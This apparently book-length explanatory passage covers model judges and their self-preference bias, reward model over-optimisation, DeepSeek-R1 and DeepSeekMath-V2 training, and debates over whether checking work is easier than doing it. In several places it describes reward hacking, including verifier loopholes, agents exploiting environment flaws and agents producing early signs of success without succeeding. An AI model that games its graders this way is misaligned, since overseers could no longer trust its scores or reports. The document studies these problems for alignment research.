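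By 2026, newer models were writing rubrics and judging answers. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to write rubrics, and *Rubricon* (2026) trains Qwen3.5-9B with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. Model developers also use judges, as the Qwen Team did for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Some developers combine judges with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a system that checked answers directly where it could and used rubrics elsewhere. The combination outperformed either method alone.

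A judge can also be trained. A *generative reward model* writes out its assessment instead of producing only a number. To train one, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading models score the same answers and takes the median score on each criterion. It then rewards the reward model for matching those medians in the correct format. DeepSeekMath-V2 applies a related idea to mathematical proofs.

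### Judges that favour familiar text

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested for bias by comparing each judge's ranking of its own medical answers with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did. In a test on general prompts, *UDA* (2025) found that judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges' ratings.

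The preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that judges built on Qwen models favoured one another in nine of 12 pairings. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favour models trained on data the judges generated. When one builder both writes a successor's examples and scores its answers, the score can therefore rise simply because the successor sounds like the builder.

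Hiding the names of the models does little to reduce the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing the names reduced it by about 8%. Removing the rubric did not weaken the bias, and separate work cited in that paper found that it persists even when the criteria are fully objective. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had more success with changes to the style of the answers and to the judge's training data, both of which helped reduce the bias. Taking the median of several judges' scores limits the influence of any one judge, but it offers less protection if the judges come from the same family.

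### Order and length

Judges also respond to features unrelated to quality, such as the order in which answers appear. Lee and colleagues showed each judge the same pairs of summaries twice, reversing the order the second time. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small for 56%. The researchers averaged the two results, which cancels a fixed preference for one position. But if the judge responded only to position, the average gives little information about which summary is better.

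Length is harder to correct for, since a longer answer can really contain more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction within direct preference optimisation, the method Yuan and colleagues used. The correction changed the balance between quality and distance from the original model, but it did not stop quality from falling with too much training and may have made the fall worse. Another approach is to tell the judge what to ignore. The instructions in *MetaRubric* (2026), for example, require correct substance and rule out credit for tone, headings or merely being on topic. Rubrics seem to help judges focus. When Gunjal and colleagues made good medical answers worse, a rubric helped judges of every size identify the better version more often, and it helped the smallest judges most.

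### When a higher score means a worse answer

Even a fairly accurate judge can fail if a model is optimised too heavily for its scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treating its score as the true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimised a language model against one of the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

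To measure how far training had gone, they used the KL divergence, which expresses how much the trained model's probabilities differ from those it started with. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

A simpler method, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, followed R(d) = d(α − βd). In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β how quickly it fades. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score under reinforcement learning peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7. It returns to its starting value at d = 7.4, and any further training leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

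Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's limited training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Bai and colleagues had seen a similar problem in 2022, when over-trained assistants became too harsh or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, used all 16 principles when labelling, and used probabilities as labels instead of definite choices. The answers then seemed better and more varied.

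Larger reward models lowered β in Gao and colleagues' tests, and more training data also helped, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons left the proxy little better than chance. A penalty on the KL divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. A further option is to retrain the reward model on fresh answers as the language model changes. If training covers the distance d in k equal steps and the formula starts afresh at each one, the total is

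k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

so retraining adds βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not test it. Lee and colleagues tried a related remedy by dropping the reward model and having the judge score each new answer directly. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a reward model trained on the same judge's choices, or 56% after correction for length.

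The gold standard in these experiments was itself a model, so they did not test whether a judge's assessments match what people want. In practice they may not match, and the reward model can also misrepresent the judge. Over-optimisation is one form of *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. Agents can also reward hack by exploiting flaws in their environments.

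### A judge that does not act

In Constitutional AI, the feedback model answered one multiple-choice question at a time. It had no tools and made no plans, and ordinary code turned its answers into a training set. The assistants it helped train were not very agentic either, since they only held conversations.

The same kind of judge can now train systems that act over many steps. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trains research agents, which search for sources and write reports. For each criterion, its judge receives only the question, the finished report and that criterion, and scores how well the report meets it. Another check compares the report's claims with the pages it cites. The judge does not need to be able to do the research. Reinforcement learning makes the searches and decisions behind high-scoring reports more likely, so a judge with almost no agency can help make another system more agentic.

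Restricting the judge to short tasks would therefore not prevent this. How well the training works depends instead on whether the judge can recognise good work from what it is shown, and whether the agent sometimes produces it. A research report suits this arrangement because the judge can see much of what matters in the text. But a report that misses a crucial source can still get full marks if the rubric does not mention that source.

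## DeepSeek-R1: learning from one's own checked answers

A model can learn from its own attempts at questions whose answers a simple program can check, even when the reasoning is long. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, the program compares that answer with a known one, and training makes reasoning that led to a correct answer more likely. The model that writes the attempts and its successor are versions of the same model, and no judge has to read the reasoning.

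### STaR

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried this with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They showed GPT-J ten questions with worked reasoning and had it reason through 9,741 more. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it, and had the new model try the questions again. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

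In such a loop, the model learns nothing from the questions it fails, so it stops improving when it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each failed question as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They left the hint out of the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

GPT-J scored 36.6% on CommonsenseQA when prompted with worked examples, and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. With the loop, it scored 68.8%, or 72.5% with hints, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%, and the hints made little difference.

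Wrong reasoning can pass a check that looks only at the final answer. With five choices, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and some of the reasoning that passed only asserted that the chosen answer fitted the question. Making the attempts more random produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The starting model must also succeed sometimes. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin learning this way even on addition.

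### R1-Zero and the group-relative advantage

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, applied the idea on a much larger scale and used reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from failed attempts too. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a text-prediction model with 671 billion parameters, without showing it any worked solutions. They prompted it only to give its reasoning and then an answer, each between its own markers.

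The reward came entirely from fixed rules. One part was for correctness, which a program checked by comparing the answer with a reference or by running code against tests. The other part was for using the markers properly. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen long training with them lead to reward hacking. They also left out mathematical proofs, whose correctness is hard to determine. DeepSeekMath-V2 later addressed this gap by training a model to grade proofs.

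For each question, the model writes a group of attempts, and the training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

Aᵢ is the attempt's *advantage*. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative one less likely. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless step in a successful solution as much as the decisive one.

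Rare results count for more. A single success in eight gets +2.65, while seven successes get only +0.38 each. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Programs typically add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is why Self-play SWE-RL rewards tasks of suitable difficulty. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, so if it solved a question 1% of the time, a group had about a 15% chance of containing at least one success.

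An older method, proximal policy optimisation, usually trains a second model of similar size to predict the final reward from a partial answer, much as AlphaZero's v predicts the result of a game. Guo and colleagues note that this prediction is hard when a model may later revise what it has written. They use the group's mean reward instead. The training objective also limits how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of an attempt, and it penalises divergence from a reference copy of the model. Guo and colleagues replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to its starting point.

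### Longer reasoning without demonstrations

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, R1-Zero's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. Nature published a version of the paper in September 2025, and Nature Asia's summary of it also gives the 77.9% figure.

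The responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. R1-Zero increasingly checked its work and explored alternative solutions. At one stage, it suddenly began using "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. In one attempt to solve an equation with nested square roots, it stopped partway through the algebra and started again from the first line.

The reinforcement learning included no demonstrations of these habits, but the base model's earlier training text may have contained examples. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, and web pages with answers generated by OpenAI models. R1-Zero may therefore have learned part of its reasoning from other models' output.

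### R1 and the smaller models

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make a more usable model, called DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions. People rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues also used an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to help build the grader for programming answers. It wrote programs that generated test inputs for contest problems. They used existing correct submissions to discard invalid tests, then selected tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

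The model fine-tuned on the rewritten solutions followed instructions better than R1-Zero but scored lower on AIME, at 59.0% compared with 77.9%. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 74.0%. The resulting model generated about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, which Guo and colleagues combined with 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks for another round of fine-tuning. In the last round of reinforcement learning, they used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME.

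DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's outputs. The original abstract of *DeepSeek-R1* lists six, built from Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues report that the smaller models reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. They learned from a stronger teacher model, a method called distillation, whereas R1-Zero improved without a teacher.

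### Whether the ability was already there

R1-Zero's training, unlike AlphaZero's, has no tree search to improve on the model's own choices. It selects among answers the model already produces, so it might only make the model give its best answers more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this possibility with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a solve rate of p on a problem has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of solving it within k attempts. At p = 1%, the model almost always fails on a single attempt but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. To estimate pass@k for a problem from n attempts, of which c are correct, researchers use

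pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two correct attempts out of eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and the trained model solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

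Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The base model also overtook the trained one at large k across several model families and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one comparison on AIME 2024, the trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that its base model solved. In a test on only two problems, the base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions.

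By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1's outputs scored higher than its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. They concluded that a stronger teacher can give a model new ways of reasoning, while this kind of reinforcement learning makes its existing ones more reliable.

A lucky guess can inflate pass@k in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved. But they seem to have been lenient at times. One AIME solution that they print as correct reaches the right answer only because two arithmetic errors cancel out. It gives 1,924 for a sum that is really 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. In the same solution, the base model rejects a negative number of people and tries again, so this kind of self-correction does not require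 reinforcement learning.

### Longer training and newer evidence

Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, not R1-Zero, and left open whether larger-scale training would overcome the limit. Their longest run on Omni-MATH lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. At 128 problems per step, their run went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, while R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times. The fall in pass@256 may therefore be partly due to repeating the same problems.

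*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports this explanation. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the general name for training on checked answers. The paper argues that overtraining lowers overall pass@256 whether or not the model learns anything new, so it looks separately at problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable during training, including problems from a benchmark outside the training data. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it.

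However, a model may still be able to solve a problem that it failed 256 times. If it solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Some of the apparently new successes may therefore be rare ones that became more common.

Training can also make a model lose the ability to solve some problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on problems that a base model usually fails but can solve with repeated attempts, where this risk is greatest. The paper proposes a way to preserve these solutions but does not claim that the method finds new ones.

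Studies of the models' internals also give mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in training and clear by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviours. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes a model's outputs but not how it internally represents arithmetic errors. These results are compatible, since a model could develop new reasoning habits without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

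*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how greater reliability can itself produce new abilities. If every step of a solution must be right, the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the steps are independent and training raises the reliability of each from 80% to 95%. The chance of completing a 20-step problem then rises from about 1% to 36%. The original model would probably have solved that problem within 256 attempts, so the gain looks like existing ability made more reliable. On a 60-step problem, however, the original model has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of succeeding once in 256 attempts. The trained model succeeds in nearly 5% of single attempts, so the same improvement in each step looks like a new ability.

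This matters for agency because an agent often has to complete many steps in order and cannot always try again. R1 was still far from being a strong agent. It could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. DeepSeek's method depended on reliable answers to check against, but the model generating the attempts did not need to plan or act over a long task.

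## DeepSeekMath-V2: training a model to grade proofs

A solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, like the AIME solution whose two errors cancelled out. Many mathematical problems also have no final answer to check. Every attempt to prove that there are infinitely many primes ends with the same statement, so a grader has to check the steps before it. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training for this reason.

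Proof assistants such as Lean can mechanically check only proofs written in a formal language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, then used its grades to train a second model to write them. Models trained only on final answers had not learned to grade proofs, and often called them valid despite obvious errors.

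### A verifier trained on expert scores

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs. Its first attempts were short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

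The grader, which the paper calls a verifier, receives a problem, a proof and the scoring guide, but no reference solution. It describes any faults it finds and then gives a score s′. In reinforcement learning, its reward was

R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Here s is the experts' score, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 receives half the maximum reward.

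This reward has a loophole because it doesn't depend on which faults the verifier lists. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero. The verifier might miss this, flag a correct step instead, and still earn the full reward by scoring the proof 0. Anyone who relied on that feedback to repair the proof would change the wrong step.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses too, according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores, and added its output as a third factor:

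R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. But the verifier had been trained to get high scores from the meta-verifier, so the gain may be partly an artefact of that training.

### A writer that assesses its own proofs

The researchers trained the proof writer with reinforcement learning, using the verifier's score as the reward. Hard problems usually take several drafts, so the writer has to find flaws in its own proofs. At first, when asked to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

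They then required the writer to follow each proof Y with an analysis Z and a score s′ of its own. The reward became

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z), with R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta(Z).

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, which also serves as s. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the writer explains its faults correctly and scores it 0, but nothing if the writer claims it is perfect. For a proof worth 0.5, an accurate assessment earns 0.62 and a claim of perfection earns at most 0.50. A correct proof in the right format earns at least 0.76, so the writer never gains by submitting a flawed proof and admitting its flaws. These figures assume that the verifier scores the proof correctly, and a flawed proof that it mistakes for a correct one can still earn 1.

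### Automatic labels for harder proofs

As the writer improves, its mistakes become more subtle, and the verifier is more likely to miss them in a single reading. The proofs it misjudges are the most useful ones for training the next verifier, but they need reliable scores. Shao and colleagues first sped up the experts' work by showing them several of the verifier's analyses for each proof. They later automated the labelling as follows:

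1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model makes m further assessments of whether the fault is real. The analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label. If no analysis reports a fault that survives the second step, the label is 1. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

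Reading a proof more times makes the verifier more likely to catch a flaw. If one reading catches a certain flaw 20% of the time, 16 independent readings will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But readings by the same model are not fully independent. If the verifier never notices some kind of error, extra readings do not help, and a proof with that error enters the training data labelled as correct.

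The second step relies on the fact that confirming a fault is easier than finding it. A reader who is told that step seven of a proof divides by zero only has to check that step.

In each round, the researchers trained the verifier first, then started the writer from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier itself started from a model that could both write and grade proofs, so the verifier and the writer it helped train were versions of the same model.

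In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements when checked, but they don't give a rate of agreement. People had written the scoring guides, and experts had scored the first proofs and the analyses for the meta-verifier. In earlier rounds, experts also labelled proofs with the model's help. The training signal therefore started with human judgement, and the verifier extended it to proofs that no person had scored.

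### Competition results

For competitions, the final model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this revision for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts marked the highest-scoring proof.

The model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where it solved five of the six problems, and on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four of the six and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. This compares scores but not effort, since the model could write hundreds of drafts in each round. The Putnam problems had also been public for almost a year,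 and solutions may have been in the model's training text.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records the same IMO score, 35 out of 42, for models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google DeepMind's score was officially certified. Experts marked DeepSeek's proofs for its developers, so its grading was closer to OpenAI's.

The evidence is weaker where DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, the verifier ranked DeepSeekMath-V2 above GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area of mathematics. But the verifier had helped train DeepSeekMath-V2, and the tests of judges for Constitutional AI and similar methods showed that model judges can favour familiar text.

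Like the judge in Constitutional AI, the verifier needed very little agency because it read only one proof at a time. The writer learned to find faults in its own work and recover from them over many drafts. This is one part of strong agency, although the writer only produced proofs.

### The claim that checking is easier

This kind of training works only while the verifier can distinguish the writer's good proofs from its bad ones. Many researchers expect this to be possible because they think checking work is generally easier than producing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a large body of code with subtle bugs. People are poor at finding such bugs but can much more easily judge whether a bug flagged by a model is real.

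Computer science has a precise version of this idea. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes". Filling in a large Sudoku grid may take a very long search, but checking a completed one takes a single pass over its rows, columns and boxes. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve, though nobody has proved it.

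The analogy has limits. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot show that solutions are easy to check in general. It also guarantees an easy check only for "yes" answers. For example, one failing input proves that a program has a bug, whereas no single input proves that it has none. Finally, the theory describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with problem size, which is of little use for predicting which tasks are easy for a particular language model.

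Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), treats ease of checking as something that varies from task to task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

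- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result closely tracks quality;
- solutions can be ranked by degree, not just passed or failed.

Proofs that need an expert reader lack the second and third properties. DeepSeek's verifier supplies both, with some loss of accuracy. Checking can also be made easier in advance by writing an answer key, a test suite or, as in DeepSeek-V3.2's training environments, a checking program for each task.

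Wei supports his law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Success on popular benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well AI can learn tasks that are hard to check.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the generation-verification gap in several families of language models. For a generator f and a verifier g, they define it as

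gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f),

where J is the average quality of the answers. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and assessed each answer once, and the researchers kept the answers it rated highly. If 40% of all its answers to a question are right, and 50% of those it keeps, the gap is 10 percentage points. The *relative* gap divides this by the room for improvement, here 60 points, which gives 17%.

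On two sets of mathematics problems, the gap was about zero or negative for the smallest models, so filtering their answers did not help. With some ways of asking for the assessment, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The gap also depended heavily on the task. On trivia questions, it was below one point for models of every size, probably because recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

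Song and colleagues also tested models on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, whose solutions a short program can check instantly. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing from filtering. So a task that a program can check easily may still be too hard for a given model to check.

Song and colleagues also used one model to verify another's answers. The gap grew when the verifier was more capable and shrank when the generator was, and a weak verifier was not guaranteed to improve a strong generator's answers. When a model trained repeatedly on answers it had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of the model's size. Pass@k also fell for large k, possibly because the models failed to recognise answers that were correct but rare.

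These were base models from 2024 or earlier and had not been specially trained as graders. DeepSeek tried to maintain the gap by retraining the verifier in every round and using more computation on difficult proofs. Its results suggest that developers can widen the gap, but Shao and colleagues did not test for how many rounds this can continue.

### The case against

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking a solution is not generally easier than producing one. For example, it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. Wentworth's later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* explains why he thinks the issue matters. He attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, the view that solutions are generally easy to check, which would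 let people delegate almost any kind of work, including to AI systems. If that view is wrong, people may get work that passes all their checks but is bad in some way they can't detect.

One reply is that a grader does not have to judge every possible program. It can reject whatever it cannot follow and ask for something simpler, such as a program without loops or one with a proof that it stops. Mathematicians treat proofs with missing steps similarly. This works well when the person or model doing the work is trying to be clear. Reinforcement learning makes grading harder because it makes the model more likely to write proofs that pass, including those that pass only because the grader made a mistake.

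Another reply, suggested by Leike's example, is that a grader can get help from critics who point out faults. Finding a security hole in a large program may take weeks, but once somebody describes the hole, others can test whether it exists. DeepSeek's meta-verifier also relies on reported faults being easier to check than to find. This help is limited, because if no critic reports a fault, the work may be sound or the critics may all have missed the same fault.

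Other faults take a long time to show. Wei's example is a new diet, which is easy to propose but takes years to test. Similarly, an agent that manages a software project might choose a database that works well until the product has a million users. Developers can train on an early sign of success, but an agent can learn to produce that sign without succeeding. DeepSeekMath-V2 offers no evidence on this problem, because everything that makes a proof right or wrong is in its text.

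There is also evidence that models are poor at correcting themselves without outside feedback. DeepSeek's proof-writing model overlooked flaws in its proofs before it was trained to assess them. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave itself a 10 more often than any other score.

Training seems to reduce this problem. On 31 problems considered for the 2024 IMO, DeepSeek's trained writer produced better proofs when it had more rounds to revise them, up to eight. The proofs it scored highest were also much better than its average proof. DeepSeek measured both improvements with its own verifier, but the competition results, which experts marked, also support them. Because the writer learned to judge its proofs from a verifier trained on experts' scores, the results show that a model can learn to correct itself, but not that it can learn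 this without such scores.

### When most answers are wrong

A checker's error rate matters more as a task gets harder. Suppose a solver is right 5% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 answers, 500 are right, and the checker accepts 450 of them. It also accepts 475 of the 9,500 wrong answers, so only about 49% of the answers it accepts are right. If the checker accepts just 1% of wrong answers, it lets through 95 of them, and about 83% of the answers it accepts are right.

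| Solver is right | Checker accepts wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 49% |
| 5% | 1% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 31% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 82% |

The same checker can thus be good enough for an easy task and nearly useless for a hard one. If the solver's success rate falls tenfold, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers must also fall roughly tenfold to keep the accepted answers equally reliable.

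DeepSeek makes its checker stricter by requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks, but this also makes the checker more likely to reject valid proofs. If each check independently has a 1% chance of rejecting a valid proof, the proof has only a 53% chance of passing all 64.

Models have very low success rates in research mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which models screened 700 open conjectures from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. After experts reviewed the results, 13 problems counted as addressed. Eight already had solutions in the literature, and only five of the solutions seemed to be new. *Bolzano* (2026), which made 3,800 automated attempts at open problems, also relied on people to assess what its models produced.

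The best available checkers still seem too lenient for such work. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested whether models could reject flawed proofs and correctly explain what was wrong. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, succeeded on 55.8% of the flawed proofs. Two others accepted more than 95% of valid proofs but rejected and correctly explained less than a third of flawed ones. Some failures were correct rejections with wrong explanations, which would still have kept bad proofs out of a training set. Counting these as successes raised the average rejection rate by 12.3 percentage points.

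Stricter checking procedures can help. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a checker that examined every step caught all ten flawed proofs in a small test, while the ordinary checkers missed the flaws. But it accepted only eight of the eleven valid proofs. It rejected one for relying on a convention that experts take for granted but the problem did not state. Ten flawed proofs are also too few to show a low error rate, because a checker that accepts a quarter of flawed proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

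Using cheaper models to check proofs is another compromise. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that leading models judge proofs well, but reports that they were too expensive to use on a large scale. The smaller models it tested were either too inaccurate or biased towards certain models' proofs.

The harm from false acceptances depends on the training method. A student that imitates accepted answers learns from the wrong ones just as it does from the right ones. In reinforcement learning, a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones gives them average rewards of 0.90 and 0.05, so training still favours the right ones. Consistent with this, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that noise mainly slowed learning as long as the rewards remained informative.

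But averages can hide a systematic mistake. If one kind of wrong answer always passes, it earns 1, more than the 0.90 a right answer earns, and training will favour it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that model judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones. An imbalance between these two kinds of error can also cause severe mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers, according to work cited in *Rate or Fate?* (2026).

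### Weak graders and strong students

If a capable model has a less capable grader, it might simply learn the grader's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

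(student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the student with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. The researchers also tried adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. This helped most when the student was much larger than its supervisor. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, it raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. The students recovered only about 10% of the gap when trained as reward models for ChatGPT, which was the task closest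 to grading.

Burns and colleagues attributed the gains to what the student already knew from pretraining. A weak supervisor does not have to teach a new skill if its labels are good enough to show which skill the task requires. Students trained for too long began to copy the supervisor's errors, especially when the gap between the models was large. The researchers also warned that human-level skills may be easier to bring out than superhuman ones, because pretraining text contains examples of human performance.

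Later work clarified when this succeeds. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived limits on the student's error and found that the weak model must itself generalise well and have confidence that matches its accuracy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that students trained with the simple method often performed worse than their supervisors when the data changed between training and use. Learning how much to rely on each of several weak supervisors reduced the problem.

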